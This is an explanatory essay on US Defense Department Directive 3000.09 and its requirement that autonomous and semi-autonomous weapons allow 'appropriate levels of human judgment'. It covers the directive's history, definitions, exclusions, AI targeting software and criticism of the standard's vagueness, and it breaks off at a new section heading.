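# The US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force

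## The Pentagon directive and where its wording came from

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers how far a weapon may go in finding, choosing and attacking targets by itself, and whose approval such a weapon needs first. The department issued it in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is a single sentence, paragraph 1.2.a of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose last ten words are widely quoted: "Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems will be designed to allow commanders and operators ..."

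An autonomous weapon, roughly, is one that picks and attacks its own targets once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has picked. The sentence applies to both. (The department, which most people call the Pentagon, has also used a second name, the Department of War, since an executive order of September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes.)

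A directive is an order from the Pentagon's leadership to the rest of the department. It sets policy and assigns responsibility for tasks such as testing, training and approval. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed this one in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, signed the 2023 version. Congress did not pass it, and no other country has agreed to it. It applies to the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations and every other part of the department. It covers every stage of a weapon's life, from design and purchase through testing to use in combat.

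Paragraph 1.2.a, though, is about design. The people who build and buy a weapon have to make it so that a commander can exercise judgment with it. The next paragraph, 1.2.b, covers whether a particular commander then judges well. It requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (a force's standing orders on when it may fire).

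### What the law of war requires of an attacker

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaty and customary rules on conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules bind anyone who launches an attack. Under distinction, the attacker may target only enemy fighters and military objects, never civilian objects or civilians taking no part in the fighting. Under proportionality, the attacker must not strike if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Under precautions, the attacker must do what is feasible to confirm what the target is, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol that sets these rules out most fully, but it accepts the core of all three.

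Someone has to judge what counts as excessive and what was feasible in the time available. A person using a rifle or a guided bomb usually knows what the target is when making that judgment, but a person using an autonomous weapon has to make it before the weapon has found anything. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an old example in his 2022 commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The Israeli Harpy drone can circle over an area for up to nine hours until it detects a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, and then it homes in on the source and attacks. Whoever launches a Harpy has to settle distinction and proportionality hours ahead for every radar it might find. The directive's sentence makes sense only if we recognize that people have plenty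 of judgment to exercise over a weapon that nobody is steering.

### Why the Pentagon wrote it

In 2012 the Pentagon was getting conflicting advice about autonomy. That summer the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists. On 19 November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic released a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The directive came out two days later. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described it as the first policy any country had announced on such weapons.

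A Pentagon working group led by Paul Scharre had already written the directive when the campaigners spoke out. Its text can't have been a reply to them, because a policy for the whole department can't be drafted and cleared in two days, though the campaigners may have influenced when it was signed. Scharre's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), published by the think tank CNAS, goes through the later version line by line and is useful as a drafter's reading of what changed.

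According to its purpose clause, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) sets guidelines to minimize "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive defines an unintended engagement, in wording FAS quoted at the time, as the use of force "resulting in damage to persons or objects that human operators ..." as targets. The definition includes cases where a weapon hits the intended target but causes more collateral damage than the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

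The listed causes of failure include accidents, such as human error, coding errors and lost communications, and enemy actions, such as jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and tampering in the industrial supply chain. The list also includes unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so a weapon that works exactly as its engineers built it can still count as having failed if it meets something they didn't foresee.

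An engagement is "unintended" if nobody meant it to happen. If a commander deliberately sends a weapon against an unlawful target and the weapon hits it, the result may be a war crime, but it is not an unintended engagement. The directive deals with such cases through paragraph 1.2.b and legal reviews of each weapon. Its stated purpose is narrower than many readers expect of a policy on what the press calls killer robots. Critics of these weapons often object to a machine making the decision to kill at all, even when it works perfectly, and the stated purpose does not address that objection. The judgment sentence is part of what is mostly a safety policy, and it reads most naturally as one of the safeguards, because a person who understands the weapon and the situation is supposed to notice when the two don't match.

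### What the 2023 reissue kept and changed

The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gave several reasons for reissuing the directive: a commitment to responsible policy, advances in technology, changes in the department and the world, and, last, the department's own deadlines for updating directives. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the update, put the deadlines first. He told reporters that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years and that this release "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", Breaking Defense reported. The directive's dates fit his account. As first issued, the 2012 text was to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the department renewed it. An administrative revision of May 2017, the amended Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*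 (2012), no longer has that clause, but the new version still came out only two months after the tenth anniversary.

The 2023 directive changed one word in the sentence on human judgment, replacing "shall be designed" with "will be designed." It drops "shall" elsewhere too, so this looks like house style. Scharre treats the sentence as unchanged and adds that a real change would have been very significant, because the phrase had become a centerpiece of the US position at the United Nations. The 2023 directive is slightly stronger in making the military services responsible for applying the policy to weapon design. Their 2012 list of duties mentioned human judgment only in connection with training operators, while the 2023 list opens with a duty to design and develop weapons that allow it.

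Human Rights Watch (2023) saw keeping the old wording as a missed opportunity. The organization credits the sentence with recognizing the value of human judgment, which it considers essential for complying with the law of war, but complains that the new version does not resolve the old ambiguity.

The text around that sentence changed more, with some requirements loosened and others tightened. The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon works as anticipated. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The glossary now also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The 2012 text limited an engagement only in time, to a period consistent with what the commander and operator intended. The 2023 text adds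 limits on geographic area and other operational constraints. Scharre reads this as barring the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and space. That matters for weapons like the Harpy, because a commander can judge in advance what a weapon might hit only if there are limits on where and how long it searches.

Other additions reflect the ten years of AI development between the two versions. Weapons must use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and any AI in them must comply with the ethical principles for AI the Pentagon adopted in 2020. A new working group supports the officials who approve autonomous weapons.

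The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they would not start selecting their own targets if the radio link failed. The 2023 text has no equivalent clause. The omission matters less than it may seem, because a weapon designed to select its own targets after losing the link would now count as having an autonomous mode and would need senior approval unless an exemption applied.

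*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone 2023), the Pentagon's own news story, quotes an unnamed official calling the reissue "a clarification, not a major change". That description fits the judgment sentence. It fits the exemptions from senior approval less well, since Scharre finds that they now cover more defensive weapons than before.

The 2023 reissue also dropped the word "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon, though it kept the word in the sentence about judgment. In 2012 the definition covered weapons that could select and engage targets without further intervention by "a human operator", which became "an operator" in 2023. Related definitions changed in the same way, and "human-supervised" weapons became "operator-supervised" ones. The Pentagon's announcement gives no reason for the edit. Scharre points out that the glossary defines an operator as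 "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", and he sees no need to worry about machines controlling machines. Under that definition "human" was redundant, and removing it changes nothing of substance. The Congressional Research Service was still quoting "human operator" as the directive's text in March 2026.

### Two common errors

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", although people who have not read it, and some who work under it, tend to believe that it does.

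When the new version came out, Horowitz said, "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," as *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* reported in Breaking Defense. The Congressional Research Service also says the directive is not a ban, and blames news reports for the confusion. The directive requires three top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

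The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the 2023 text, and Allen, writing for CSIS about the 2012 version, found it nowhere in Pentagon policy. He was correcting senior officers. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said a similar requirement for lethal force against people was "well within our current policies". But Allen points out that the policy allowed autonomy for the very purposes Pelini was working on, and exempted it from the senior approval. An officer who makes Pelini's mistake may rule out a defensive weapon that the policy does not forbid.

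A Defense Department official was still making this error in June 2026, citing Directive 3000.09 for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop" in a statement to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may well describe how US forces have operated, but the directive does not require it. The error probably comes partly from the way academics sort weapons, by whether a human is in the loop, on it or out of it. Those labels match the directive's semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous categories fairly well, which makes it easy to assume that the Pentagon permits only the first.

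### The rival phrase, and a rewrite

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal meetings began in Geneva in 2014. Since 2017 the discussions have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus, so one state can hold up a result. Many states and campaign groups there want the law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons, while the United States has promoted the directive's phrase instead. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls the two phrases equally ambiguous.

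The American wording is now under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

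## Which weapons count as autonomous under the directive

Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon by whether the weapon or an operator selects its targets. The glossary to the 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

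How clever the machine is doesn't matter. A missile with superb image recognition is semi-autonomous if it only ever goes after the ship an operator chose. The Harpy could find and attack radars in the early 1990s, with the electronics of the time, and Tan, writing for Just Security, calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. (The "arguably" hardly seems necessary, since no operator picks the radar.)

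Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. The operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has malfunctioned. If the operator does nothing, the weapon attacks, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't attack until an operator selects a target.

The glossary does not define a "fully autonomous" weapon, though the phrase is very common in public arguments. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Jordan Schneider, Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, objected to the phrase "because nobody knows what they mean".

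The judgment standard and the rules on testing and legal review apply to all of these classes. Only the senior review depends on whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous, and some autonomous weapons are exempt from it. A manufacturer whose weapon is classed as semi-autonomous must still build it so that people can exercise judgment when using it. But the weapon avoids two reviews by three of the Pentagon's top officials, which gives program managers a reason to prefer that classification.

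### What it means to select a target

The glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". A semi-autonomous weapon may therefore find, track and identify objects by itself, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target in the final approach, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it attacks. Recognizing an object as an enemy radar counts as selection only if the weapon also marks it for attack.

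An operator can also select a "specific target group", meaning a discrete group of potential targets. The glossary's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets doesn't qualify, nor does a specific type, such as one model of tank.

In a hypothetical example, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on) spends 40 minutes searching an area 20 kilometres by 20. At 150 km/h it flies 100 kilometres in that time, and if its sensor covers a strip 4 kilometres wide, it can scan the whole area once. The operator can choose from three settings.

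If a munition sends back video, its software highlights everything that looks like a radar, and the operator taps one for it to attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The operator has selected an individual target, no matter how much the software did to find it. The weapon is still semi-autonomous if the radio link fails a second after the tap, because the operator has already selected the target.

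Suppose reconnaissance has found an air-defence battery, a radar with several launchers, in a particular wood, and the operator designates that battery before launch. The munition flies out, finds the battery and hits one of its vehicles, without a human choosing which one. The weapon is still semi-autonomous, because a particular battery is a discrete group in the same way as a particular formation of tanks. But the munition must engage only the designated battery. If a second battery of the same model is eight kilometres away and the munition can't distinguish the two, the operator has to plan the flight so that its sensor never covers the second battery, which nobody has selected.

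An operator chooses an area, a 40-minute window and a model of radar, then launches a munition to attack any radar of that model. Under the directive's glossary, a type of target does not count as a specific target group, so the operator has not selected any targets in the directive's sense. The munition selects them, which makes it autonomous. If the operator has a video feed and an abort button, the munition is operator-supervised, but it still counts as autonomous.

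The airframe, the warhead and most of the code could be identical in all three cases. If anything, the any-radar setting needs the least sophisticated software, since matching a signal to a library is easier than telling two identical batteries apart. Yet including that setting changes the approvals the munition needs. The senior review covers weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation", so unless an exemption applies, the three officials must review a munition that has all three settings, even if every commander plans to leave it on one-radar.

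A target group may also scatter before the weapon reaches it. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have dispersed to find cover. Tan thinks the directive's text leaves it uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. In Tan's view, such a hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice of target, and it's unclear whether the commander who approved the strike would be accountable if it were unlawful.

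An operator who selects every tank in a formation has arguably selected each one wherever it drives, but only if the swarm can distinguish those tanks from all the others nearby. If it can't, it is attacking by type, and a swarm that took off as a semi-autonomous weapon has become an autonomous one in flight. This could plausibly happen, since a tank moving at 30 km/h covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes. The glossary gives no distance or time after which tanks that separate stop counting as a group.

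### Real weapons on either side of the line

The directive's glossary classes homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided their users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones an operator selected. Horowitz gives the example of a missile that homes on radars. A pilot believes there is a legitimate enemy radar ahead and fires. Some distance out, the seeker turns on, detects a radar, which might be on the roof of a school, and steers the missile into it, with "no human supervision or control of any kind" after launch.

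This missile differs only slightly from the any-radar setting. Both home on a type of signal, and no one is watching either. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot had a particular radar in mind and good reason to expect only that one in the seeker's view. Under the definitions, a pilot who fired the same missile, unmodified, into an area on the chance of finding a radar there would be using it as an autonomous weapon.

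Close-in ship defences count as autonomous weapons. Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down incoming missiles. When too many arrive for people to handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that finds and hits them automatically. Nobody selects the individual missiles, so the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon. It is operator-supervised if the crew can stop it in time. By Horowitz's count, about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, many of them simple automated systems like this one. The directive exempts most such defences from senior review but still classes them as autonomous.

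The Patriot air-defence system is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in its automatic mode, in which it fires on incoming threats unless the crew intervenes. It is semi-autonomous when the crew approves each engagement.

The US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can find a group of warships after launch and pick out its target from among them. If an operator designated that particular group, the missile is semi-autonomous, since the glossary gives a flotilla as an example of such a group. If the operator instead sent the missile to look for any destroyer of a given class, it would be autonomous. The distinction does not depend on how dangerous a weapon is, so a missile that selects which ship to hit, with perhaps 300 people aboard, can be semi-autonomous even though a gun that shoots at missiles is autonomous.

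Some weapons could select targets, but their users don't use that ability. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, which can recognize and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", or supervising, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The Altius might fit both of the glossary's definitions, since an autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to engage only what an operator selected.

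The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Two other provisions keep this exemption from resting on stated intent alone. Acquisition rules must require officials to document the weapon's intended use before formal development and again before fielding, and combatant commanders may not use or modify the weapon in a way that would have needed approval without getting it. Still, the two classes may differ only in a software setting and a standing order.

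Outside observers cannot check whether an operator meant a weapon to strike a particular target. A 2021 UN report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's strikes. The lack of a link doesn't settle the dispute, because the drones would count as semi-autonomous if an operator had chosen their targets before the link ended.

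People outside the Pentagon often define autonomy more strictly than the directive does. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. They consider Russia's V2U drone the closest. Tan, relying on Ukrainian intelligence, reports that the V2U can already find, select and attack targets with no operator. This disagreement matters little under the directive, which counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects what it hits, even if it can't plan a route.

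### What the directive leaves out

Some things fall outside the directive altogether, and so outside the judgment standard too. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

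The exclusion of unguided shells and manually guided missiles is easy to explain, since neither selects targets. The exclusion of mines is less obvious. A mine resembles an autonomous weapon because it explodes when someone disturbs it, with no operator involved, but mines have their own treaty rules and US policies. The cyber exclusion covers malicious software that spreads and selects targets without human help, even though the directive applies to non-kinetic force delivered by a weapon system.

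The exclusion of unarmed platforms matters more in practice. A scouting drone may search a valley, identify vehicles and pass their coordinates to an artillery unit on its own, but the directive doesn't apply to it, because it carries no weapon.

The directive doesn't define "weapon system" but refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has long used the phrase for one or more weapons together with the related equipment, people and means of delivery they need to work. It is unclear how much software counts as "related equipment", and the answer now matters a good deal in deciding which systems the directive covers.

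### Targeting software and the argument over the definition

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, a digital command platform made by Palantir, in all its regional commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Horowitz describes it as a dashboard that gathers information on enemy forces and may give commanders increasingly specific recommendations. The Pentagon used many similar AI tools to plan strikes in the war with Iran, according to Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

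Suppose a program like this recommends a radar as a target, an officer approves, and a crew fires a guided missile at it. The missile is semi-autonomous because a human selected the radar, though it's an open question whether approving a machine's suggestion amounts to real judgment. On the most natural reading, the program isn't a weapon system, because it fires nothing, so the directive doesn't apply to it. Horowitz also treats decision-support tools as a separate class. The officer and the crew are still bound by the law of war, and the Pentagon's general principles for AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from the people who use it. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't require the program's developers to test it as they would a weapon, or to design it so that the officer can exercise judgment over the use of force.

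The glossary lists pointing out targets to an operator among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. Strangely, the directive covers this function when it is built into a missile launcher but, on the natural reading, not when the same code runs on a server at headquarters.

Bondar and Mande would close this gap by defining an autonomous weapon system as any "agent", in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They argue that the present definition already depends on function rather than hardware, and that people associate it with drones only out of habit. In Ukraine, they write, drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and a single small drone can occupy three to six people. They argue that fighting with thousands of drones therefore requires software to assign targets, and that this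 software will in time make the lethal decision. They also draw on the White House memorandum that ordered the rewrite. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct what a system does.

The proposal gives the right result for software that both picks targets and orders drones to attack them. Horowitz would probably see less need for it, because he thinks effective autonomous weapons generally won't have a data link, so a program that runs only in the cloud can hardly power one. That prediction is sensible for jammed battlefields, but the definition doesn't mention where the software runs. A drone that takes its targets from a distant server, with no human in between, selects and engages them without an operator, just as a Harpy does.

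The proposal works less well on the program that only recommends. An officer still has to approve its recommendations, so the program can't select and engage "without further intervention", and Bondar and Mande's definition excludes it, much as the current one does. But they also write that the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", and a recommendation can lead to either. The two tests therefore conflict on the most common kind of military targeting software. The word "capable" is also a problem, because if an administrator could switch off the approval step, the program may count as autonomous even while officers are approving every strike.

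Tan would keep the definitions and clarify them. The Pentagon should spell out how tightly bound a specific target group must be, which would deal with the scattered tanks, and should state where newer kinds of software belong. Tan finds it unclear, for example, where the present policy would place what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents analyze incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan's proposal therefore doesn't classify the recommending program, but asks the Pentagon to do so. This is less ambitious than redefining autonomy, but it avoids calling a program an autonomous weapon when a human approves everything it suggests. Tan recognizes the proposal's weakness, which is that if autonomy comes to lie in a network of connected systems, rules written for individual weapons will be harder to apply, whatever examples the glossary gives.

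Congress has been considering a simpler approach: regulating the software without deciding whether it's a weapon. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon revise its policies, including the directive, to cover AI that helps to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes committee language that lists target development and "engagement recommendation" among the uses. This would clearly cover a program that recommends targets or engagements, and Clark called it a "big change". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate committee's version is more detailed and would require the systems it covers to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

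The rewrite of the glossary could also change which weapons a statute covers. A draft amendment to the House bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), takes its definition of an autonomous weapon system from Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation". If Congress enacted that wording, the Pentagon could widen or narrow the law by changing the directive's definition.

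## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

A weapon can find and hit a target with nobody at the controls and still meet the standard, because the standard concerns the decision to use force, not the operation of the weapon. The March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service (CRS) primer explains that the phrase does not require manual control, but rather "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" to employ the weapon. According to the CRS's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person must assess the situation and decide to send the weapon in, after which it can operate on its own.

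The service works for Congress, so its reading doesn't bind the Pentagon. But the primer draws on the fullest official explanation of the phrase, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which the United States submitted to the expert group in Geneva. The paper is older than the 2023 directive, though the sentence it explains has barely changed since.

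### Whose judgment, about what, and when

The sentence names two kinds of people, commanders and operators. With the loitering munition that searches an area for any radar of a given model, the commander decides whether to attack air defences there at all, whether a civilian airport nearby makes the risk excessive, and whether this munition is a better choice than a guided bomb. The operator enters the area, the time window and the radar model, checks them, and launches. The munition later compares a signal with its library, but that isn't judgment in the directive's sense, because the sentence uses the word only for people.

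The sentence doesn't mention engineers, although they decide much of how the weapon behaves. An engineer at the manufacturer chose how closely a signal must match the library before the munition dives, and the commander relies on that choice, probably without knowing about it. The directive covers engineers' work through its rules on testing and interfaces.

The standard requires judgment over the use of force, which covers more than the moment of firing. It includes the choice of weapon, place and time, the reasons for attacking, and the legal decisions. The United States told the expert group that the commander must make the judgments that distinction and proportionality require, and that nobody has to program the machine to determine whether a target is a military objective. People can settle that question in advance in at least two ways. They can confine the weapon to an area that is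 itself a lawful target, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery crews shell an area. Or they can set it to react only to a signature that civilian objects don't normally have, such as the emissions of a military radar.

Both methods replace a question that is hard for a machine, whether a target is lawful, with an easy one, whether it is inside a set boundary or emits a particular signal. This works only when the answer to the easy question reliably indicates the answer to the hard one. In Horowitz's example, a military radar on the roof of a school emits the right signal, but striking it could be unlawful. Before launching such a weapon, a commander mainly has to judge when the two answers might differ.

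The 2018 US paper states openly that the wording reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting.

People can exercise the judgment at several points. During design, the military decides what the weapon must let its users see and set. During planning, a commander matches the weapon to the target and the surroundings. At activation, someone decides that the plan still fits the facts. During the attack, a supervisor may be able to stop it. Few weapons allow judgment at all of these points. A ship's crew can watch its defensive gun and switch it off, but nobody supervises a Harpy after launch. The directive doesn't require judgment at any particular point, so an unsupervised weapon can comply if people exercised enough judgment beforehand.

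The risk lies between a weapon's activation and its attack, because the facts can change in that time. In the 2018 paper's example, the two sides agree to a ceasefire after a commander has authorized a strike. The engagement may then count as unintended even if the weapon hits its authorized target.

### The parts of the directive that give the phrase content

The sentence would be vague on its own, but the paragraphs under it in the Department of Defense's 2023 text give more detail on what a weapon needs before people can judge sensibly how to use it.

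The plainest of these is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get new input from an operator before going on. Suppose the radar-hunting munition has a 40-minute window and has found nothing by minute 40. If its radio link works, an operator can give it another ten minutes. If the enemy is jamming the link, it has to stop. This rule matters so much for weapons that nobody supervises because it limits how long a judgment made in advance remains valid.

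The directive gives no figures for how long or how widely a weapon may search. The limits must be consistent with the users' intentions, and a commander can intend a search of 40 minutes or 40 hours. A longer, wider search makes it harder to predict what the weapon will encounter, and the directive leaves it to the commander to notice when they can no longer do so reliably.

The interface rules require a display that trained operators can readily understand, for example because it shows which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. The system must also give transparent feedback on its status, since an operator who doesn't know that a weapon is in automatic mode can hardly judge whether it should be. Finally, there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

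For weapons that contain AI, the department's ethical principles also require the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A munition out of radio contact can't receive an order to stop, so presumably it would have to detect the unintended behaviour itself, a capability that is hard to build. The directive doesn't explain how the principle applies to such a weapon.

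The military services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. They have to review training and doctrine periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do under realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it.

Human judgment depends on testing, because a commander who decides before launch is relying on a forecast of the weapon's behaviour. If trials show that the munition mistakes an airport's weather radar for a military radar on one pass in 20, the commander can keep it away from airports. Without the trials, an equally conscientious commander would be guessing. The directive therefore requires realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and further tests if the software changes after the first operational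 trials.

All these provisions create the conditions for good judgment, but none measures whether anyone exercised it. A trained crew with a clear display and an extensively tested weapon could still launch it without thinking.

### Why no single level is appropriate

The directive's glossary defines "target selection", "operating state" and even "operator", but not "appropriate". For that word the usual source is the 2018 paper, where the United States called it a flexible term, since "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The Congressional Research Service still relied on that passage in 2026. According to the paper, the right level can differ with:

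- the weapon system
- the domain of warfare (land, sea or air, for instance)
- the type of warfare
- the operational context
- the function within a weapon, since a computer may do some jobs better than a person

A ship's missile defence can appropriately operate with much less human involvement than a long-range strike weapon. If a ship's radar detects a sea-skimming missile 25 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, the crew has 83 seconds to respond. A gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres has only five seconds to hit it. If four missiles came at once and a person had to approve each shot, the ship would probably be sunk. The system fires at missiles with nobody aboard, often over open water, and the people who switched it on are present to switch it off. They use their judgment to decide when the threat justifies automatic mode, which directions to cover and what speeds count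 as hostile. The 2018 paper cites the Phalanx, the Aegis ship-defence system and the Patriot as cases where less human involvement might be *more* appropriate, because the machine hits incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

Now suppose a strike missile flies 800 kilometres at 800 km/h to look for a group of warships with hundreds of people aboard. Planners may have had days, rather than seconds, to decide on the strike. During the hour of flight, a ferry doing 30 km/h can travel 30 kilometres, easily far enough to enter the area where the missile will search. Because more can go wrong here and planners have more time to think, an appropriate level of human judgment would plausibly include a careful look at civilian traffic, a small search area, and perhaps a link through which the missile can receive new instructions.

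The ship's crew and the strike planners don't fit neatly on the scale from less judgment to more that the word "levels" suggests. The crew makes almost no decision about each missile, but it is present throughout. The planners may think hard about each target and then have no way to intervene. The 2018 paper doesn't settle which of them exercises more judgment, because it lists factors without ranking them or giving a method for combining them.

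The United States expects that as engineers improve autonomous functions, those functions will be more appropriate than manual control in more situations. A weapon that needed a person's approval for every target in 2018 might not need it in 2028, even if the wording of the standard stays the same. Supporters would call this flexibility a strength, while critics consider it the main problem with the standard.

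### Is the standard too vague to constrain anything?

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic complained in 2023 that neither version of the directive is clear on what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or on who will determine it. Spelled out as an argument, with the last step supplied, the objection runs like this:

1. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum amount of human judgment.
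2. The Pentagon, which wants to use the weapons, also decides what is appropriate for them.
3. When an organization applies a rule with no minimum to itself, the rule doesn't restrain it.
4. So the judgment standard doesn't restrain the Pentagon.

One reply is that flexible standards are normal in law. Courts judge whether a driver took reasonable care without setting a correct speed for every bend and weather condition. The law of war also relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible". A fixed time for human review would work badly because 30 seconds per target would be fatally long for a ship under attack and far too short for a strike missile. The United States added in 2018 that technical change could make any fixed standard obsolete soon after its adoption. A weapon that would be indiscriminate with today's parts might, with better parts, spare more civilians than the alternatives.

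This is a good reply to anyone who wants a number, but it doesn't rule out a minimum requirement. For example, the rule "a person must decide to activate the weapon, knowing roughly what it might attack" would still apply however much sensors improved. The Congressional Research Service already interprets the directive as containing a rule like this, although the directive doesn't include it explicitly.

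The comparison with reasonable care also does not refute the second premise. A judge or jury decides whether a driver was careful, and as these decisions accumulate, other drivers can learn from them what to expect. No outside body decides whether a weapon allows appropriate human judgment, and the Pentagon has not published a comparable set of decisions.

Defenders can also point to the tests and reviews. Unless a weapon is exempt, the officials conducting the senior review check it against a list of criteria. The first criterion repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it makes those officials responsible for applying the standard without explaining what it means. Other criteria add specific requirements, including the limits on time and area and a design that accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets.

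The first premise is true of the word "appropriate" but only partly true of the directive. A weapon fails the directive's requirements if it keeps searching for targets after its time limit, or if its trained operators can't tell what it is doing, regardless of what anyone considers appropriate. The standard therefore excludes some weapons, so the conclusion as stated is false. The second premise is true because the officials who review a weapon work for the same department as those who built it, even if they are different people. The third premise may well be true of rules with no minimum, but the directive as a whole does set one.

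A narrower objection remains, and I think it is correct in substance: the directive sets minimum conditions for informed judgment but no minimum for the judgment itself.

 It can tell a manufacturer that the display is too confusing. It can't tell a commander how much thought a target deserves.

### When a person only approves what a machine recommends

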